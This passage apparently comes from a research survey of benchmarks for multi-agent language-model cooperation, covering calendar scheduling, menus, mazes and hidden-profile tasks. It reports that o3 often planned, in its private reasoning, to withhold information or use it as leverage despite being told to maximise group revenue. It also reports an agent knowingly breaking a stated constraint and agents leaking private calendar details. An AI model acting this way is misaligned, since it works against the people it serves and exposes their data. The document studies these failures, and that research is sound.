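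The language-model results are now mainly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions as the assistant in 77 conversations with people. These conversations were longer than those between two people and ended with lower scores. When GPT-3 played both roles, the conversations were longer still and the scores were even lower. The assistant often repeated nearly the same proposal, invented flights, or promised one thing and proposed another. It asked general questions, such as whether the user had any other preferences, while human assistants asked questions that narrowed the choice.

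GPT-3 also took over conversations that people had begun. In city planning, it did better when it received more of the human conversation, but it still did much worse than the human pairs even when it received everything except the final proposal. In the reviewer game, it failed no matter how much it received, because it couldn't combine the scores into a good matching. In flight planning, it beat a random proposal but did no better when it received more of the conversation.

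These experiments are valuable today because of how the researchers scored them. They plotted the reward against the number of words and marked the average score of a random proposal on the same chart. Their formal objective subtracts a penalty for talking from the reward, but they reported the two separately in the results.

### CalBench

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also tests fairness and privacy, and uses teams of five agents instead of pairs. Each agent manages one person's calendar and can't see the others. Each calendar has 16 slots, which may be free, blocked, or filled with errands or earlier meetings that the agent can move for a penalty. Five new meetings arrive one after another, each for three of the five people. The program that generates the tasks starts from a hidden schedule that works, so a solution always exists.

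Each meeting goes through four steps:

1. The agents talk, in private messages or group chats. An agent outside the meeting joins in if somebody contacts it.
2. Agents from outside the meeting may move entries in their own calendars to help.
3. The three participants independently enter the meeting and make any moves it requires.
4. A program checks the result. The meeting succeeds only if all three chose the same slot and every earlier meeting still matches across calendars.

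In 45 of the 90 tasks, moving any errand carries a penalty of 1. In the other 45, the penalty is 1, 2 or 3. The agents were shown these as 1, 10 and 100, because models in pilot runs treated 1, 2 and 3 as much the same. Every five-agent team included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, plus one of Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Plus or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An exact solver, given all five calendars, finds the lowest-cost schedule for the meetings the team placed. An agent's excess cost is the amount by which its own cost exceeds its share of the cost in the solver's schedule, or zero if it doesn't. The standard is demanding because the solver can plan for all the meetings together, while the agents receive them one at a time.

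| Model | Success, equal costs | Excess cost, equal costs | Success, varied costs | Excess cost, varied costs | Unfairness, varied costs | Leakage, varied costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 0.26 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 0.44 | 81.7% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% | 0.25 | 78.5% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83.2% | 0.40 | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |
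| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.44 | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93.3% | 0.40 | 79.3% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.6% | 0.18 | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |

With equal costs, every model's average excess cost is below half a unit and none stands out. With varied costs, the average for GPT-5.4 Mini rises to 1.49, two and a half times the next highest. This difference is hard to see from success rates. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama have almost the same success rate, but Llama's excess cost is about a sixth as large.

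The teams are mixed, so each model's success rate partly reflects its teammates. If one agent writes down the wrong slot, the meeting also fails for two others. A missed meeting adds no scheduling cost, so excess costs make agents that often fail look better than they should. Zou and colleagues therefore also calculate an adjusted cost, a deliberately high estimate. For each missed meeting, it adds the difference between the agent's costs in the most and least costly complete schedules.

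The agents placed all of their meetings in 358 of 630 instances, and 26% of those still had some excess cost. The share ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 42% for both GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick, so Llama's low average with varied costs doesn't mean that it reliably found the lowest-cost schedule.

### Costs up to 1,000, and scripted baselines

An earlier version of the study used teams of five copies of one model, and some errands cost as much as 1,000 to move. When costs varied, mean excess cost ranged from 12.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1,159.17 for GPT-5.4 Mini. The different teams may explain part of the contrast with the newer figures, but the scale of the costs matters a great deal, because a few bad moves dominate the average when one errand can cost 1,000. In one game, a GPT-5.4 Mini team's schedule cost 4,200 when the best schedule cost 6. GPT-5.4 Mini agents tended to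 call a slot "difficult" whether moving the errand cost 1 or 1,000, while Gemini 3.1 Pro agents often stated the cost as a number.

It is impossible to tell how bad 1,159 is without a baseline. Zou and colleagues wrote several programs that schedule the same meetings with fixed message formats and no language model. In one, every participant sends the cost of every slot to an organiser, who picks the slot with the lowest cost for the group. In another, the organiser proposes one slot at a time and the others reply only whether it is possible. In the earlier version, both programs scheduled all or nearly all of the meetings. The first had a mean excess cost of 20.28 and the second 4,558.31.

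Even the GPT-5.4 Mini teams did far better than a procedure that ignores costs, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro teams did slightly better than one that reveals all costs. The Gemini teams could beat the full-disclosure program because it finds the best slot only for the current meeting and never moves an earlier one, so it is a useful reference point but not an upper limit.

### Fairness and privacy

A team can keep its total cost low by always inconveniencing the same person. If $e_i$ is the cost that agent $i$ bears above its share in the solver's schedule, which may be negative, and $\bar e$ is the team's average, Zou and colleagues measure unfairness as

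$$|e_i-\bar e|.$$

If one of five people bears 3 extra units and the others bear none, the average is 0.6 and that person's figure is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If all five bear 0.6, everyone's figure is zero.

The measure of excess cost already partly reflects how the cost is divided between the agents. Suppose two schedules have the same total cost, and the solver happens to choose the one in which Ana moves an errand instead of Ben. If the team chooses the one in which Ben moves an errand, his excess cost is 1 and Ana's counts as 0, so the average is positive even though the team's total cost is no higher than the solver's. For a pair with a shared reward, the team's total cost is the cleaner measure, and fairness matters only if the agents act for different people.

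For privacy, the researchers measure how much an observer learns about each slot in another agent's calendar. If the observer starts at 50% for every slot and ends with probability $b_k$ that slot $k$ is occupied, the leakage is

$$\sum_k\,|b_k-0.5|.$$

Learning four slots for certain gives a leakage of 2. This measure works for the scripted programs, whose messages have a fixed meaning. For language models, the researchers ask each agent after every meeting to rate how its beliefs about the others' slots have changed, from −3 to 3. They count only changes towards the truth, treat a change of 3 as one slot, and subtract five slots to allow for what the task may require. A separate language model that judged the messages found more leakage, so they regard their figures as a lower bound.

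The agent that spoke first in a meeting leaked 4.71 slots, compared with 3.78 for the others, but its excess cost was no different. It had to offer or rule out slots before it knew what the others would reveal.

Agents still need to leak some information, since the others need to know which errands are expensive to move. GPT-5.4 Mini suggested its own slots about as readily as other models but revealed much less about its costs and constraints. It had the second-lowest leakage with varied costs, and the highest excess cost and unfairness. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked the most in both settings and had the lowest excess cost when costs were equal. But Llama had both the lowest leakage and the lowest excess cost when costs varied, so leaking less doesn't always lead to a higher excess cost.

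Besides its private time slot, each calendar entry has a private description, such as a medical appointment, which nobody needs in order to schedule a meeting. In the earlier games with teams of one model, 35 of 36,858 messages revealed such a description, while 19% passed on information about one person's free time to someone else. A single count of leaks would therefore mostly measure the sharing of free time, which is often useful, rather than the rare leaks of descriptions, which may be serious.

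### What to report together

When two agents share a reward, an evaluator should report how often their solutions are identical, valid and optimal, where "optimal" means the best solution possible given their pooled knowledge. The evaluator should then report the excess cost or the position in the range, and state how failures count. The same table should include the number of tokens and a random or silent baseline. If the agents act for different people, the evaluator should also measure fairness and leakage of private information.

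Combining these measures into one number is sometimes necessary, because training needs a single reward and a buyer has to pick one system. But the weights can then determine which system ranks higher without the reader seeing them. Suppose one pair finds the 36-coin trip in 12 messages and another agrees on a 28-coin trip in two. The first pair ranks higher only if the score deducts less than 0.8 coins per message, and nothing in the game determines the size of that deduction.

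In CalBench, Zou and colleagues keep separate ratings for scheduling success, cost and privacy, so a model can gain on one and lose on another in the same game. Their public ranking still uses a single number to order the models. They rank the scripted programs by success first and use cost only to break ties, so a tiny advantage in success outweighs any difference in cost.

With varied costs, Llama 4 Maverick did at least slightly better than GPT-5.4 Mini on every measure in the table, so it ranks higher however the measures are weighted. The choice between Llama and DeepSeek V4 Pro depends on how much the user values privacy relative to scheduling meetings. DeepSeek scheduled 84% of its meetings and Llama 77%, but DeepSeek leaked more than four times as much about its owner's calendar.

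## Finding out why a pair fell short

Two copies of Jeknić and colleagues' best agent missed the joint optimum in 55 of 100 games. In any of those games, a player might have left out a coin count, misread one, settled on a poor corridor too early or ignored the solver's trip. These mistakes can all lead to the same low score, and reading the chat doesn't always show which one occurred. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 242 logged cases in which language-model agents had worked at cross purposes, and could turn only 39 of them into a clear question about what a partner knew. Rerunning the same problems with one thing changed is more reliable.

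### Five versions of one problem

| Version | In the travellers' game |
|---|---|
| One agent with everything | One agent gets the joint coin total for every corridor |
| One agent with two partial documents | One agent gets both players' lists and has to combine them |
| Two agents with everything | Both players see both sets of coins and have to agree on a trip |
| Two agents with split information | The ordinary game |
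| Any of these with an exact solver | A program finds the best trip from the counts that an agent gives it |

One agent with everything is the full-information baseline. Each comparison between versions tests for a different difficulty:

- If one agent with everything misses the optimum, it can't reliably solve the problem, however well it communicates.
- If it does worse with two partial documents than with one complete document, it has trouble merging them.
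- If two agents do worse with split information than when both see everything, they are losing something in the exchange.
- If two agents with everything do worse than one, they have trouble agreeing. If they do better, they are catching each other's mistakes or benefiting from extra attempts.
- If a solver raises the score, calculation was part of the problem.

The model and the problems have to stay the same, and the number of attempts should too, as far as possible, because two agents who talk for six rounds have more chances to notice an error than a single agent that answers once.

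The effects don't just add up. In Wang and colleagues' menu-planning task, the solver helped single Qwen3-32B agents a lot but helped pairs far less, because a good menu required both correct information and correct calculation. An evaluator who tested the solver only with pairs might have concluded that calculation hardly mattered.

### Menus and job assignments

Wang and colleagues tested every version except the one with two partial documents. They created 180 tasks, 60 in each of three settings:

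- **Menus with ratings.** Two agents choose dishes for two guests. Each agent knows one guest's rating of every dish and about half of the ingredients in stock.
- **Menus with described guests.** Each agent knows about half of the ingredients and reads an incomplete description of both guests, which may mention allergies, health goals or favourite cuisines.
- **Job assignment.** Three agents divide up to 10 jobs among themselves. Each knows its own skills, its own time and other private resources, and part of the team's shared supplies. A leader makes the final decision.

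Each team consisted of copies of one model and could talk for up to six rounds. The table shows the average reward without a solver, as a percentage of the best possible reward. "Team" means agents with split information, and "single" means one agent with all the information.

| Model | Ratings, team | Ratings, single | Descriptions, team | Descriptions, single | Jobs, team | Jobs, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
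| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 56.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 | 97.4 | 78.5 | 92.5 | 53.5 | 79.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 65.0 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 | 94.6 | 28.2 | 84.6 | 49.7 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 34.6 | 90.0 | 38.3 | 78.1 | 53.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.6 | 91.5 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 55.2 | 57.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B both did badly as pairs on menus with ratings, but for different reasons. GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.6 when given all the information, so it could plan a menu but lost most of the reward because it had to work through dialogue. Qwen3-32B scored 10.9 under the same condition, so better communication alone would hardly have helped.

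GPT-5.1 pairs scored almost as well as the single agent on menus with ratings, but 11 points lower on job assignment and 35 points lower on menus with described guests. In that last setting, only 60% of the pairs' menus were valid, while all of the single agent's were. The pairs should have been able to share what they knew about ingredients, because all their menus were valid when they had ratings. One possible explanation is that messages had a length limit, and the guest descriptions left less room for the ingredients.

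Wang and colleagues switched off the models' internal thinking so that they would all use similar amounts of reasoning, although the prompts still asked for written reasoning. The models might do much better with thinking on, so the scores are more useful for finding where a team falls short than for judging what these models can do.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

In job assignment, some weaker models scored higher as a team than as a single agent with all the information. The differences were small enough to be due to chance without a solver, but much larger with one. With a solver, GPT-4.1-mini scored 68.0 as a team versus 44.8 as a single agent, and Qwen3-30B scored 60.0 versus 36.2.

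It seems odd that splitting the information should help, so Wang and colleagues reran job assignment with four of the models and let all three agents see everything.

| Model | Solver | One agent with everything | Three agents with everything | Three agents with split information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | no | 91.7 | 95.5 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | yes | 93.4 | 99.1 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | no | 79.8 | 87.8 | 53.5 |
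| DeepSeek-V3.2 | yes | 89.3 | 93.9 | 80.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | no | 58.5 | 79.5 | 60.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | yes | 63.4 | 81.5 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | no | 40.5 | 55.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | yes | 44.8 | 96.3 | 68.0 |

Without a solver, GLM-4.7 scored 58.5 as a single agent and 60.1 as a team with split information, as if splitting the information cost nothing. But a team with everything scored 79.5. Working as a team therefore added 21.0 points and splitting the information took away 19.4:

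$$60.1-58.5=(79.5-58.5)-(79.5-60.1).$$

For GPT-5.1, working as a team added 3.9 points and splitting the information subtracted 15.3. Comparing only the single agent with the ordinary team would understate the loss from splitting the information for every model in the table.

In one game, a single agent worked out that three jobs would take 7 units of a worker's time when only 6 were available. It noted that this broke the rules but still assigned the worker all three jobs. In the team version, the worker rejected a proposal that exceeded its limits.

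Split information lowers a pair's score partly because the agents have to keep track of what they have heard while they work out a plan, not only because they fail to pass on facts. A solver takes over part of that work, and with one, DeepSeek-V3.2's loss from split information fell from 34.3 points to 13.3.

### A good plan that the team didn't use

Another comparison uses a solver and needs no extra games. The solver calculates the best plan from an agent's own estimate of the situation, so the plan's real value shows how much the agent had learned. If the team's final score differs from that value, it is because the team submitted a different plan.

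| Model and task | Reward of the solver's last plan | Reward of the team's plan | Team used the solver's exact plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, menus with ratings | 94.2 | 93.1 | 86% |
| GPT-5.1, jobs | 96.7 | 76.1 | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, menus with ratings | 94.2 | 89.8 | 71% |
| GLM-4.7, jobs | 78.1 | 64.4 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, menus with ratings | 42.3 | 25.3 | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, jobs | 58.6 | 52.5 | 22% |

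In job assignment, the GPT-5.1 teams lost only about 3 points through wrong estimates, and another 21 because they never adopted the solver's exact plan. They already had nearly all the information they needed, so exchanging more facts could hardly have helped. GLM-4.7 lost 22 points through wrong estimates and 14 by departing from the solver's plan, so it needed to improve both its estimates and its planning.

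In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, a team rejected a good plan. The team had 341 units of ingredients, of which one agent saw 63, another 74 and the leader 204. The prompt told them to add these amounts up, and the solver did so and proposed a feasible plan. But two agents compared the plan with only the amounts they could see and concluded that it used too much. The leader could see more but went along with them, and the team ended up without a valid plan. A similar misunderstanding might explain the GPT-5.1 result, because GPT-5.1 teams with a solver scored 99.1 when every agent saw the full totals.

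Wang and colleagues also counted how often agents overestimated a quantity. On menus with ratings, GPT-5.1 overestimated 36% of quantities on average, and GPT-4.1-mini 56%. These errors explained only about 8% of the variation in how far pairs fell behind the single agent. Many were probably harmless, since overestimating an ingredient doesn't matter if the pair never uses it. Evaluators should therefore measure how much errors reduce the reward, as the comparison with the solver's plan does, and not just count them.

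### Two halves of a maze

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on three versions of a 6-by-6 maze task: one agent with a complete map, one agent with two half-maps, and two agents with one half-map each. They ran each version 100 times per model. Shi and colleagues later adapted the task to study calibrated messages.

The pairs could write whatever they liked, but both agents had to agree on each move, and they had at most 50 turns. GPT-4.1 then read each conversation and extracted the route. If the shortest path has $a$ steps and the pair ends up $b$ steps from the goal, the score is

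$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

A pair that stops 2 steps short on an 8-step path scores 0.75.

About half of the models solved nearly every maze with the complete map. Roughly a third did clearly worse with two half-maps, so they had trouble merging information even without a partner. Almost all the models did worse in pairs than alone. Pairs of GPT-5 were an exception, averaging 0.99, and their few failures happened because the grading program misread their route descriptions. Pairs of o3 scored 0.88. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes alone, but its pairs scored 0.39 and reached the goal in only 1% of attempts.

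Most conversations ended within 20 to 40 short messages, so running out of turns or memory doesn't explain the gap between the pairs and the single agent. But the single agent wrote out its whole route and could revise it once, while the pairs had to agree on one move at a time. Davidson and colleagues didn't test pairs in which both agents had the complete map, so the gap they measured combines the difficulty of exchanging map information with the difficulty of agreeing on moves. Wang and colleagues' experiments separate these two difficulties.

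Some failures began with a misunderstanding. In one conversation between two Grok-3 agents, one wrote a cell's row first and the other wrote its column first, so "(1,2)" meant different cells to them. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the agents could agree on both positions without noticing the problem. They could have caught it by comparing coordinates for another cell, such as the one to the right of the start.

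### What a strong first message contains

In its first message, o3 fully defined a coordinate system, stated where the start was, asked for the missing parts of the map and suggested what to do next. GPT-4.1-mini explained what the map symbols meant in its first message but didn't propose coordinates or clearly state where the start was.

To test whether such differences matter more generally, Davidson and colleagues had language models label 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. They gave each pairing a grounding score based on whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps, and combined the maps early. Pairings with higher scores tended to get further through the maze, with a correlation of 0.69.

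Planning more than three moves ahead was associated with better results only when the agents had also done this grounding. That makes sense, because an agent that hasn't heard its partner's half of the map can only guess at a long route. The link between grounding and success remained after adjusting for model strength and maze difficulty, but it is a correlation, and an unmeasured skill could explain part of it.

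An experiment with mixed pairs gives more direct evidence. When o3 spoke first in a pair with GPT-4.1-mini, they scored 0.77 and reached the goal in 52% of attempts. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, they scored 0.62 and reached the goal in 31%. When it spoke second, o3 partly copied its partner's style. It still suggested coordinates, but it no longer tried to establish the whole map, and it planned only the next few moves.

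Davidson and colleagues also let o3 open the conversation and then replaced it with a second copy of the weaker model. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the result, even though o3 had seen only half the map and so couldn't have revealed the route. The longer two weaker models had talked before o3 was brought in, the less it helped.

However, a weaker maze solver can be the better opener. Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to write short messages, and when it opened for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the pair scored 0.54. The mid-sized Gemini 2.5 Flash writes more, and when it opened for Flash-Lite, that pair scored 0.71.

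### Facts that nobody mentions

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied what happens when agents don't realise they know different things. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks for larger groups, mostly of four agents. The tasks are hidden profiles, which psychologists developed to study human groups. The facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the facts that reveal the right answer are each known to only one member.

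In one task, a group must flee to a town across a bridge, a town reached through a tunnel, or a hill. Everyone knows that the town across the bridge has hotels with supplies, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. Only one agent knows the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, so an agent may not see why its own fact is worth mentioning.

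Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups with the facts split among their members chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 98.1% with all the facts and 67.1% in groups.

Li and colleagues then changed one feature of the discussion at a time to find the cause, using GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks. A single agent with all the facts scored 73.3% on those tasks.

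| Version of the group discussion | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| An extra agent summarises everything said so far | 10.0% |
| The prompt states that agents have different information | 36.7% |
| The prompt tells agents to share everything | 46.7% |
| One agent has the role of a dissenter | 49.2% |
| Every agent lists all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

The agents could use facts once somebody had stated them, so the main problem was that facts went unstated. Summaries of the discussion can't supply those missing facts. Telling the agents to share everything closed less than half of the gap to a single agent with all the facts, so a protocol should enforce disclosure rather than just encourage it. Groups that had listed all their facts beat that single agent, much as teams with all the information did in job assignment.

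These failure rates don't carry over directly to pairs or to ordinary problems. Li and colleagues chose tasks in which the shared facts mislead, and a pair has no majority to pull a member towards the wrong answer. People also find such tasks hard. Human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

### Facts that arrive but don't help

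*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found failures at a later stage. The study split the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents. Every agent had to submit the answer for the whole data set. Most of the experiments used larger groups, but the paper reports results for pairs separately.

| Type of task | One GPT-OSS-120B agent with everything | Two agents with split data |
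|---|---|---|
| Each agent summarises its own data and the team combines the summaries | 96.7% | 82.0% |
| Each agent mainly needs data from its neighbours | 90.0% | 62.0% |
| Any agent may need data from any other | 80.0% | 41.0% |

With only two agents, "neighbours" and "any other" both refer to the same partner, so choosing whom to contact can't explain the extra loss. The more demanding tasks require the agents to exchange and combine more data.

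Success fell steeply as teams grew. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three open-weight models, averaged 61.2% with two agents and 18.1% with 100. Part of the drop came from the total amount of data, which grew with the team. Single agents given all the data also did worse as it grew. On the easiest type of task, the success rate of a single GPT-OSS-120B agent fell from 96.7% to 20.0%. A full-information baseline therefore has to use the same amount of data as the team it is compared with.

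Liu and colleagues examined about 300 logs. In 37% of the runs, an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough others. In 30%, the agents submitted different answers. In 29%, the agents had received all the data but still calculated the wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. A run could fail in more than one way.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information well but fail to combine it. The 29% support this, but the most common failure was stopping too early, before the agent had collected the information. They also point to the gap between partial credit and full success, which on the easiest tasks was 88.0% versus 62.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. This is weaker evidence, because a team can get close to the right answer without having all the data.

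A more direct test is to give an exact solver all the facts in the chat plus one agent's own information. If the solver finds the joint optimum, that agent had the facts it needed. The message audits by Chu and Shen similarly separate facts that a sender left out from facts that a reader misused.

*GenCoord* (2026) offers a way to check whether an agent uses its partner's messages at all. It pairs two equally likely tasks that look the same to that agent but have different correct answers, so an agent that ignores its partner can be right at most half the time.

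The first four-room board gives such a pair, because player 1 sees the same thing whether player 2's coins make L-K-B-A or L-B-K-A the best trip. If player 1 proposes the same trip whatever player 2 reports, it isn't using the reports.

### Agents that hold information back

Agents don't always help each other, even when helping is free. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model into a game with 100 pieces of information. An agent needs four particular pieces to complete a task. A public list shows who has each piece, and asking and sending are free. Each agent is instructed to maximise the group's total revenue, but its own revenue increases only when it completes a task itself.

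A score of 100% equals the result of a simple program that asks for every missing piece, answers every request and submits finished tasks immediately. To find out why models scored lower, Yadav and colleagues automated the requests and the replies separately. A low score with automatic requests suggests that agents aren't sending what others ask for, while a low score with automatic replies suggests that they aren't asking for the right pieces or aren't submitting their finished tasks.

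| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash replied well but was poor at asking and submitting, while o3 had the opposite problem. o3 explicitly planned to withhold information or use it as a bargaining chip in 39% of the private thoughts it wrote down, but Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

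The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret because its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when requests were automatic, which should have made the game easier. In the ordinary game, it had answered about 95% of requests, so automation must have changed how the agents behaved, perhaps because they received many more requests. The low score therefore doesn't prove that o3-mini was unwilling to help.

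The best remedy depended on the cause. A small payment for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Explicitly telling agents to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit immediately doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' revenue helped some models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

All of these results come from groups of ten whose members earned separate revenues. In the maze, where both agents succeeded or failed together, o3 was one of the best partners. The tasks differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that a pair with a shared reward should see only a joint score.

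### How far the results apply to newer models

Agents that score well with full information may still work poorly together. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) compared models on 18 tasks. The tasks didn't distinguish any two models when agents had direct access to all the information, but they distinguished five of the six pairs of models when agents had to get it from others.

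*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a team survival game. The game scores general progress and tasks that require coordination separately, each as a percentage of the maximum. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 scored 11.8% for progress and 4.2% for coordination, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8% and 17.5%. The agents also have to explore, build and fight, so these scores don't measure how well they share private information.

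GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are older than the leading models of late 2026, and most of the other results above come from 2025 models. These results don't establish how large the gap is for current models. GPT-5 had already closed the gap on small mazes, so an evaluator should rerun the comparisons with the model in question, on problems hard enough to leave room for improvement.

### Symptoms, tests and remedies

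| Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The pair scores badly, and so does one agent with everything | Give the single agent an exact solver | If the score rises, add the solver. Otherwise, simplify the problem or use a stronger model |
| One agent does well with a complete document but badly with two partial ones | Have a program merge the documents | Use a common format and let the program keep the combined record |
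| Two agents do well with everything but badly with split information | Make both list all their facts before they discuss the problem | Make the list a fixed first step, or have them ask for specific facts if it would be too long |
| The agents seem to agree but act on different things | Ask both to describe the same cell, corridor or item | Settle names and coordinates in the first message, and let the agent that does this best speak first |
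| The necessary facts are in the chat, but the answer is wrong | Give the facts from the chat to an exact solver | Allow more reasoning, or let the solver work out the answer |
| An agent's proposals don't change with its partner's reports | Use two problems that look the same to that agent but have different answers | Have it restate each new fact and work out the plan again |
| The solver finds a good plan, but the pair submits another | Compare the rewards of the two plans | Require an agent to name the constraint that the solver's plan breaks before rejecting it |
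| Agents ask for facts but don't get them | Automate the replies, then the requests | Show only the joint score, and state plainly that agents must answer requests |
| The agents submit an answer with turns left and facts missing | Block submission until they have exchanged the missing facts | Have a program check a list of required facts before it accepts an answer |
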